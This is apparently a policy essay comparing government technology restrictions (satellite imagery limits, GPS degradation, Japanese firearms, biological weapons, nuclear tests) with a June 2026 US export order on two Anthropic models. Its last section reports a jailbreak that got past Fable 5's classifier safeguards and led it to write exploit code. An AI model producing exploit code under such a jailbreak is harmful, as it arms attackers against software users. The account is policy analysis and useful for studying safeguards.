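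The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 made it easier for private companies to get a licence for an imaging satellite. Under a directive that President Clinton signed in March 1994, officials would look favourably on applications for satellites whose performance matched something already on sale, or planned, anywhere in the world. Russia was by then selling two-metre images. Within weeks, the US government licensed a one-metre satellite, and in September 1999 that project launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to offer one-metre images.

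For years after that, the US government generally limited commercial images to a resolution of half a metre. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could distinguish 0.41 m, but its owner had to coarsen the images to 0.5 m for everyone except the government and customers the government approved. In June 2014 the Department of Commerce agreed to let DigitalGlobe sell images as sharp as 0.25 m, after a transition period. The company's newest satellite reached 0.31 m, so the new limit did not restrict it.

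| Year | American limit on commercial images | Sharpest images widely sold by foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 10 m | 10 m (France) |
| 1994 | 1 m, by licence | 2 m (Russia) |
| 2014 | 0.25 m | 0.5 m (France) |
| 2020 | Most resolution limits removed | 0.5 m (several countries) |

In 1988 the government was catching up with foreign sellers, but from 1994 it let American companies move ahead of them. The government was a large customer and wanted an American industry to buy from.

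The May 2020 rule made foreign availability the formal test. According to The Space Review, it sorts proposed satellites into three tiers. First-tier satellites produce images "substantially the same" as those from sources that the US government does not license, and they face few conditions. Second-tier satellites are ones that only other American companies can match, and their operators must be able to limit operations when ordered. Third-tier satellites have no equal anywhere, and the government can add temporary conditions for up to three years. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the rule would remove most operating restrictions, including those on resolution, and bar the government from adding conditions after it had issued a licence.

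The Pentagon's main worry was radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud. According to Breaking Defense (2020), an earlier draft of the rules would have limited radar images to a resolution of 0.25 m and banned sending the data outside the United States. That resolution was sharper than anything foreign companies then sold. Six years later, the United Arab Emirates had five radar satellites that matched it (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). If the United States had kept the draft rules, its companies would now be competing with a state-backed rival whose images were just as sharp, while facing tighter rules on sending data abroad.

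Tying a cap to what is available abroad avoids the worst fault of the 40-bit limit on encryption, which stayed in place while faster computers made 40-bit encryption useless. But such a cap can't support a freeze, because the permitted level rises whenever a foreign competitor improves. If that competitor's government follows the same practice, it then has a reason to loosen its own rules.

### What the government kept for itself

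By the mid-1960s, American Gambit spy satellites were taking pictures with a resolution of roughly a metre, more than thirty years before the public could buy anything similar. In 1976 the United States launched the first KH-11, which sent its pictures down by radio instead of dropping capsules of film. The government has launched improved versions ever since.

Outsiders can estimate how sharp the KH-11 satellite's pictures are. The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is about 1.22λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of light and D the width of the mirror. Analysts believe the KH-11 has a 2.4 m mirror, like the Hubble telescope. For green light, from a height of 250 km, the limit is then about 6 cm on the ground. President Trump provided some evidence in August 2019 when he posted a picture of a damaged Iranian launch pad, whose resolution analysts put at about 10 cm. At the time, American companies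 could sell nothing sharper than 25 cm.

The government therefore restricted what the public could see but did not freeze the technology. Each time it relaxed the commercial limit, it allowed the sale of images at a resolution its own satellites had surpassed long before, so it lost fairly little. Lifting the 10 m cap did not give up an intelligence advantage over the Soviet Union, which had spy satellites too. But governments with no satellites could now buy pictures of their neighbours, which hurt anyone who had relied on being hard to see.

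### Shutter control and the ways around it

Resolution limits apply everywhere and at all times. For emergencies, American licences also contain a condition called shutter control, which lets the government order a company to stop taking or releasing images of a given area. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) points out that such an order is largely protected from a First Amendment challenge because it goes to a satellite operator, not a newspaper. No court has ruled on this, because the government has never formally issued such an order. The 2020 revision requires any restriction to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

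The government has preferred other methods. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all of the Ikonos satellite's time over the country for about $1.9 million a month. Journalists and aid groups could not order new one-metre images of the war, and the government had no censorship order to defend in court. The purchase worked because Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could take such images. A second, QuickBird, went into orbit eleven days after the bombing began, and the Pentagon let the deal lapse after two months. The Pentagon couldn't buy out the market today because there are hundreds of imaging satellites in orbit, some of them Chinese.

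In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. The Department of Commerce set the limit at a resolution of 2 m and applied it to the Palestinian territories as well. A French satellite launched in December 2011 offered 0.5 m images, so under the law the limit should have fallen soon afterwards. The department lowered it to 0.4 m only in 2020, after two British-based archaeologists, Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, had spent several years collecting evidence that sharper foreign images were on sale and pressing officials to act on it.

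### Ukraine in 2025

Ukraine depended on American satellite images in its war with Russia, and many of them came through a US government portal that shares images bought from commercial companies. In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence support, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency closed the portal to Ukraine. According to several industry sources in Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025), the government had not stopped their companies from photographing the country. It could cut off Ukraine's access to the images it had bought without any rule about satellites. Users began to regain access on 12 March, the day after Ukraine and the United States held talks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

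The interruption was short, but CJR reports that companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from countries that wanted their own imaging systems, much as allied governments would worry about relying on another country's AI after the American order of June 2026.

### The Iran war in 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran led to the longest and widest restrictions so far. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than two hundred satellites, photographs most of the world's land every day. AFP (2026) reported that on 6 March the company said it would hold back new pictures of the Gulf states for 96 hours. Four days later it extended the delay to two weeks. Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, noted that Vantor was also restricting images. On 4 April Planet announced that it would withhold pictures of the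 conflict region indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported that the US government had asked every provider to do so.

The government asked companies to withhold images "voluntarily", according to the e-mail to customers printed by The Jerusalem Post. Such a request avoids the 2020 rule's limits on formal orders and is also hard to refuse. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026) reports that some operators get up to 59% of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies. Vantor, however, told CJR that it had received no explicit request and was following its own long-standing policies.

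Planet and American officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to target American and allied forces. The danger was real, since an Iranian drone had killed six American service members in Kuwait in the first days of the war. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company. News organizations reported that Iran was getting targeting data from Russia and images from China, and in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with images. In September, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) again linked Russian pictures to Iranian targeting.

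Iran even published its own collection of satellite images. The *Washington Post* took 128 images released by Iranian media, checked 109 of them against pictures from a European science satellite, and counted damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Because American companies had been withholding their own new pictures, the count relied, as Kelevitch points out, on a European civil programme and on images from Iran, the country doing the bombing. In older Planet images, the *Post*'s reporters also found ten damaged structures that did not appear in the Iranian set. This slightly supports the government's case, because it suggests that American pictures could have added to what Iran had, unless Iran had chosen not to publish everything.

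Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that an indefinite one had little further justification. He is probably right about ships and aircraft, which move, but an attacker can still use an old picture to decide which buildings to hit again. Yet Iran could get that information from its own images, whereas American reporters could not easily replace the ones they lost. Early in the war, commercial pictures had helped to show that an American strike had probably hit a school, killing 175 people, and that damage to American bases was greater than the administration had admitted. The pictures exposed the conduct of the same government that asked for the restriction, and Lair suspected that such embarrassments explained the longer ban.

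Planet lifted the restrictions in July, and customers regained roughly 250,000 images taken since 9 March, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported. BBC journalists used the images to study damage at Iranian military and nuclear-related sites, according to Israel National News. Restrictions were back by November and covered parts of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including areas with no official American presence, according to Egypt Independent's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate imaging companies that hold government contracts. In NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

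An American restriction can reach further than American law, but only if allied suppliers go along with it. Kelevitch reports that by July the European Union had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request. Similarly, in 1990 the company that sold SPOT's images cut off Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, and the Iraqi army apparently had no other good source.

Kelevitch thinks the blackout taught the Gulf states to distrust images supplied by others, and that they have responded by replacing one dependence with another. Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement in August with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which have military imaging satellites, while the Emirates got their radar satellites through a partnership with a Finnish company. But the blackout probably didn't prompt either the Pakistani or the Emirati satellite programme, since both were well under way before Planet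 withheld any images of Iran. The Emirates had their first radar satellite in orbit in August 2024, and Pakistan launched the first of its five recent satellites in January 2025.

### Degrading GPS

GPS raised the same issue in a simpler form, since one government owned the whole system and provided the signal for free. Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. It needs four satellites, three to fix its position in space and a fourth to correct its cheap clock. Light travels 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so a timing error that small throws off the measured distance by 30 cm.

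The United States built GPS for its armed forces and planned a coarser signal for civilians. In tests, the civilian signal was much more accurate than intended, to perhaps 20 or 30 m. The Pentagon did not want to give enemies a guidance system, so it introduced Selective Availability in March 1990. This varied the satellites' clock signals slightly, in a pattern that only military receivers had the key to remove. A timing error of 100 billionths of a second makes a measured distance wrong by 30 m. With Selective Availability on, civilian positions were accurate to within about 100 m, 95% of the time.

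The policy soon hampered the US military itself. Too few military receivers were available when Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, so American troops took civilian ones to the desert, and the Pentagon switched the degradation off until the following summer. Engineers had also found a way to correct the error. A receiver at a precisely surveyed spot can compare its true position with the one GPS gives, work out the error and radio the correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations for ships, so the government was paying to remove an error it was also adding. Any competent foreign army could have set up its own stations.

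In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council recommended ending the degradation of the civilian signal. Clinton promised in 1996 to do so within ten years and did it on 1 May 2000, which immediately made civilian positions up to ten times as accurate. By then the military had shown that it could jam the civilian signal in a chosen region without affecting it elsewhere. It also kept its encrypted signals, and from 2005 it launched satellites with a new encrypted signal that resists jamming better. As with the spy satellites, the public product improved after the government had found another way to stay ahead.

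### How far fear of denial built the rivals

Three other systems now cover the whole world.

| System | Owner | Key decision | Worldwide service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | United States | 1973 | 1995 |
| GLONASS | Russia | First launch 1982; revival programme 2001 | 1995, then again from 2011 |
| Galileo | European Union | Approved 2002 | 2016 |
| BeiDou | China | Approved 1994 | 2020 |

Degradation of the civilian signal can't explain most of this. The Soviet Union built GLONASS as a Cold War military system, before Selective Availability existed. Russia let it decay to about half a dozen working satellites and started to rebuild it in 2001, a year after the United States stopped degrading GPS. European governments approved Galileo after that. An accurate signal did not reassure them, because the United States could still degrade it or turn it off.

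President Chirac of France warned in 2001 that without Galileo Europe would become a technological vassal. The European Commission also promised jobs and a share of a growing market, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of dependence mattered. Private companies were supposed to pay much of the cost, but by 2007 the talks with them had collapsed, largely because few customers would pay for something that GPS provided free. The EU then paid for the satellites itself. This suggests that the fear played a part, because governments that wanted only a profitable business would have had good reason to stop.

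China had the strongest motive to build its own satellite navigation system. Chinese accounts often trace BeiDou to 1993, when the US Navy followed the cargo ship *Yinhe*, wrongly suspected of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran, and the ship reportedly lost its GPS signal. A retired Chinese officer later blamed a GPS cut-off for missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996. There is no public proof of either cut-off, and Chinese engineers had already proposed a national system in 1983. Even without such incidents, a government planning for a possible war with the United States had reason not to depend on GPS. China also joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, but was shut out of the sensitive parts and then built a global system alone.

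Fear of being denied GPS seems to have been decisive for China, and it probably saved Galileo when the commercial case failed. For Russia it was one of several military reasons. Offering the signal for free worked in America's favour. Galileo and BeiDou took more than twenty years after GPS was complete to offer worldwide service, partly because most users already had what they needed. The Soviet Union took far less time to match the atomic bomb. Many phones now combine signals from all four systems, so an enemy could still find its own position if the United States switched off civilian GPS.

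## States that stopped their own programmes: firearms in Japan, biological weapons and nuclear tests

The United States limited the satellite images and signals available to the public while it kept improving its own. Governments have less often stopped developing a weapon they already had. Japan's rulers let their firearms stagnate from the seventeenth century, President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. In all three cases, the government had an alternative or had no enemy near enough to worry about.

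### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

By the traditional account, Portuguese traders brought matchlocks, muskets fired with a burning cord, to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japan was in a long civil war, and local smiths were copying the guns within two years. Galindo García (2026) estimates in *Tools and regalia* that gunners made up about 30% of Japanese forces during the invasions of Korea in the 1590s. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of the civil war in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family governed until 1868.

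In 1607 the shogunate made the town of Nagahama the only authorized centre for making guns and gunpowder. Its gunsmiths could not travel to other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report orders to the government before selling. The government later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not need to sell in secret. Galindo García puts Nagahama's output at 387 matchlocks in total from 1625 to 1673, while lupusyonderboy's blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* treats similar figures as yearly orders. Even if the figures are yearly, output was small for a warrior class of about a million.

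The monopoly was incomplete. At Sakai, another gunmaking town, output rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to 2,500 in the 1660s, long after the 1607 order. Output fell to 500 or fewer a year by about 1700, after the shogunate had extended gun licensing from the region around its capital to the whole country. Some lords also evaded the rules. The lord of Sendai secretly set up his own gun works, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry that oversees tourism.

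Japan's guns hardly changed. By 1700, European armies had largely switched from the matchlock, which is fired with a burning cord, to the flintlock, which makes its own spark. The Japanese had known of flintlocks since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but they remained curiosities. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* describes the matchlock as the country's dominant firearm for more than three centuries.

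Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made this history famous in 1979 with his book *Giving Up the Gun*. According to the summary in Watt's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), Perrin argued that samurai had spent years mastering the sword and hated facing peasants who could learn to shoot quickly. The ruling class therefore, he said, took control of gunmaking and let it dwindle. Perrin concluded that people can control technology and, in a passage quoted by the Nippon Foundation, offered Japan as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Watt, a historian, doubted that the example of a closed feudal country in a long peace could support such broad conclusions.

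Historians of Japan have since rejected much of Perrin's account. *Giving Up the Gun* (Enomoto 2018), an article that borrows Perrin's title, draws on Japanese research showing that guns remained common, especially in villages. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745. Farmers used them to hunt and to drive boar and deer off their crops. After a large rebellion in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the next year.

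The samurai did not generally despise guns. Galindo García describes shoguns who hunted with them and schools that taught shooting as a martial art. Shooting at people became rare for other reasons. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, the shogunate punished private violence harshly, and lords and villagers had an unwritten understanding that neither would fire on the other. Enomoto therefore sees the period as one of restraint in using weapons, not of disarmament.

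lupusyonderboy quotes two historians who disagree about why the guns stopped improving. Peter Lorge thinks guns were "rendered irrelevant by peace", while Alexander Astroth thinks the shogunate deliberately ended their manufacture and development. The output at Sakai favours Lorge, since gunsmiths kept producing under the early controls as long as customers wanted guns. But Astroth has a point about the lords, who would have had trouble buying better weapons if they had wanted to prepare for another war. The shogunate also held the lords' wives and heirs hostage in the capital and made the lords spend heavily on travel and display. Peace probably did more than the gun laws to stop innovation, but the shogunate's control over the lords helped keep the peace.

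Japan's control of firearms is the closest historical match to a monopoly followed by a freeze, although the monopoly was incomplete and limited to one country. It lasted because no foreign army was threatening Japan. The shogunate had restricted foreign trade to a few partners by 1639, and for two centuries it fought no foreign war in which better guns would have mattered.

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate planned in 1855 to make 10,000 muskets, but newer American rifles soon made them obsolete. The shogunate also could not afford to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the lords buy weapons. Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that had long resented Tokugawa rule, led the forces that overthrew it in 1868. The freeze had helped the regime hold power for more than two hundred years, but it left Japan far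 behind when a stronger rival appeared, and the shogunate could not catch up without letting its enemies at home arm themselves.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that loaded biological agents into bombs and spray tanks. When Nixon ended the programme, it had finally reached fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. The weapons had not failed in testing, and in a 1968 trial in the Pacific, a cloud released from the air spread over more than 2,000 square kilometres.

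But the programme had never had a clear purpose. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Utah site after a test of nerve gas, a chemical weapon, and Congress began asking questions. The next year Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of both chemical and biological weapons, according to the State Department's annotated document list, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The review paper, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), said that the country had no fully developed policy on either. It also said that nobody was known to have used biological weapons in modern times, although Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War.

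On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The military destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but continued research on defence. Nixon kept the country's chemical weapons but promised not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones.

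Nixon said in his speech that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The weapons were also hard to use in battle, because sunlight kills many germs, the wind can carry them back to the attacker's own troops, and infected soldiers may go on fighting for days before they fall ill. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

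Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, pointed out that biological weapons added little to American power but could give a small state a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. Other countries would learn from American research that the weapons worked and how to make them. On this view, the United States could protect its military advantage by giving up a technology that would help its rivals more.

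The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive biological weapons capability, but Nixon overruled them because he thought he could already deter a biological attack. Truman had sided with the Joint Chiefs on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 because he feared the Soviet Union would build one that he could not match.

### The convention and the Soviet programme

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons made a treaty easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work on germs for medicine and defence. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. American officials could tolerate these weaknesses because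 they had already decided the United States did not need the weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, which did secret weapons work under the cover of a civilian drug business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little firm evidence until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts that President Boris Yeltsin later admitted the programme had run throughout the Cold War.

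When the United States ended its biological weapons programme, the Soviet leaders did not follow its example. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really stopped. Andrei Sakharov thought Stalin would have reacted the same way to an American halt on the hydrogen bomb.

It is less clear that the halt made the United States less safe. The country lost its lead in biological weapons, but the Soviet Union never attacked it with them, and American nuclear weapons remained as strong a deterrent as before. The Soviet programme was also much older than Nixon's decision. Many of the people running it already thought they were competing with a secret American programme, so a real one would probably not have made it smaller. The clearest victims of the Soviet programme were the people of Sverdlovsk.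 Its smallpox was a danger to everyone, because a leak could have restarted a disease that doctors had just eradicated.

Inspections might have exposed the Soviet work earlier, but they would not have been reliable. A factory can make vaccines and weapons in the same tanks, and its staff can clean up before inspectors arrive. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and expose military and commercial secrets.

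### Nuclear tests

By the usual count, the United States has carried out slightly more nuclear tests than all other countries combined.

| Country | Tests | First test | Last announced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1949 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1960 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1952 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 | 2017 |
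| India | 3 | 1974 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | 1998 |

The United States had this lead for decades before it agreed to stop testing. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted Soviet tests and invited the Americans to join him. President Reagan refused because his government wanted to test new weapons, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Gorbachev stopped again in October 1991, and France paused the following April. By then the Cold War was over and the United States had little need for new warheads. Congress passed a nine-month moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992 and President Clinton later extended.

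The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States, China and India. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The main nuclear powers have therefore relied on voluntary moratoriums.

### How the leader kept its advantage without testing

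American weapons laboratories had to find another way to make sure ageing warheads would still work. They take some apart each year to look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. Supercomputers then simulate how those changes would affect an explosion. To check the simulations, scientists compare them with records of past tests and run new experiments without a nuclear explosion. In subcritical experiments, they compress plutonium with ordinary explosives, but the amount or shape of the plutonium prevents a self-sustaining chain reaction. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat and compress tiny capsules of fusion fuel. In December 2022 one capsule released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it.

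The laboratory directors report every year on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable and whether any need a nuclear test. Maintaining the weapons without testing costs billions of dollars a year, and the government supported this work partly to win the laboratories' acceptance of a test ban. Clinton also reserved the right to leave the treaty if a weapon essential to deterrence could no longer be certified without a test.

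A ban on explosions therefore restricted nuclear weapons much less than a freeze would have. It stopped one method of improving them but left the Americans free to use others, for which they had the most money and the best test records. China can also build supercomputers and lasers, but it has only 45 tests to check its simulations against. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists thought a return to full American testing would backfire, because other countries would also test and get a chance to catch up.

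India objected to the treaty for much the same reason. It had tested only once when the negotiations ended in 1996, and its diplomats complained that the established nuclear powers could keep refining their weapons in laboratories while everyone else had to stop at a much earlier stage. The treaty also set no date for those powers to disarm. Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". India refused to sign, tested again in May 1998 and then declared its own moratorium. Pakistan did the same within weeks.

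France and China strengthened India's case by finishing their tests first. France carried out six in 1995 and 1996, and China continued until July 1996, less than two months before it signed. Defenders of the treaty could answer that continued testing might have widened the gap, since the United States could afford more tests than anyone. Many countries without nuclear weapons also wanted the ban. In 1995 they had agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to finish negotiating a test ban the following year.

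American opponents feared that the test ban would erode their country's lead. Republican senators argued in 1999 that simulation was unproven and that other countries could cheat with small explosions. The laboratories have now kept the stockpile in service for decades without a nuclear test, which largely resolves the worry about simulation, but cheating is harder to rule out.

### Secret tests and the order of October 2025

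A network of about 300 stations around the world monitors the shock waves of nuclear explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. It detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton. A country can make a small test much harder to detect by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Less of the energy enters the surrounding rock as a shock, so distant instruments record a weaker signal.

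On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explains why his meaning was unclear. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and it already does so in many ways without nuclear explosions. Trump could also have meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked Russian officials to prepare proposals for possible tests of their own.

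Eleven months later, on 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. The NNSA (2026) described the experiment as a way to improve detection of small nuclear explosions. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) linked it to allegations that China has been secretly conducting decoupled tests.

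If the allegations against China are true, they fit the incentives that the test ban created. China has far fewer test results than the United States, so it has more to gain from a small secret explosion. But weapons designers learn less from a test small enough to hide than from a full one, so cheating on this scale would narrow the American lead only slowly.

### Why these governments could stop

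| | Japanese firearms | American biological weapons | American nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | Low during a long peace | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | Falling, as simulation improved |
| Rivals | None nearby that threatened war | The Soviet Union, which cheated | Russia and China, both far behind in money or test records |
| Ability to check on others | Good for official workshops, poor for hidden guns | Very poor | Good for large explosions, weaker for small ones |
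| Holder's position afterwards | Far behind by 1853 | Behind in biological weapons, still strong overall | Still ahead |

Good verification helped but was not essential. Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme without any way of checking on the Soviet Union, because he thought the United States could deter a biological attack even if the Soviets cheated. A state could also stop despite having a close rival, as long as the rival could not gain much by continuing. But Reagan refused to stop nuclear tests, even though the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union had already paused its own, because he still expected more tests to produce something useful.

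The nuclear test ban is the best evidence that a leading country may accept a freeze that preserves its lead. For the same reason, it is hard to persuade other countries to accept such a freeze. France and China agreed to the ban only after they had done the tests they wanted, and India never agreed to it. A country behind in frontier AI would have a similar reason to hold out until it had caught up.

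The leader in AI would also need something to replace further progress, as simulation replaced nuclear tests. It could stop training more capable models and keep improving how it used the ones it had. But nuclear designers already had weapons powerful enough for any purpose their governments had in mind, while a government that expects the next AI model to be much more useful than the last has more to lose by stopping. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the United States still had nuclear weapons to protect it against a Soviet biological attack. No existing weapon clearly offers the same protection against a rival's better AI.

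## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on two of the world's most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them within hours. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government lifted the controls eighteen days later. It has since agreed with the largest AI companies on a way to review new models, but has not published it.

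### The release of Mythos and the order of 2 June

Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos in April 2026 with a version called Mythos Preview, which the company said had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Without being ordered to by any government, it limited access to a few dozen security firms, large technology companies and government agencies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

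After President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), no American company had received that label before. The two sides were still in court in July.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computers. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. According to reports cited by Chatham House, an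 earlier draft asked for 90 days, but this was shortened after companies lobbied against it.

The review was voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so the review system did not yet exist when Anthropic launched its next models a week later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale. Fable's most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, which annoyed customers.

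### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

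Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Export law counts anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, so the rule covered some of Anthropic's researchers. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). The letter also threatened prosecution, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

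Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
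| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organizations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organizations, with talks under way on adding others |

Lutnick's order barred foreigners from using the models, but for two weeks Americans could not use them either. Encryption software in the 1990s was much harder to withdraw because customers had copies on their own computers. Fable's users had no copies and sent their requests to data centres, so Anthropic could withdraw the model by refusing those requests.

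### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's guardrails and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Officials also suspected that people in China could use American models to attack US critical infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press.

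Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Before the launch, testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model immune to every jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over one narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases if the standard were applied across the industry.

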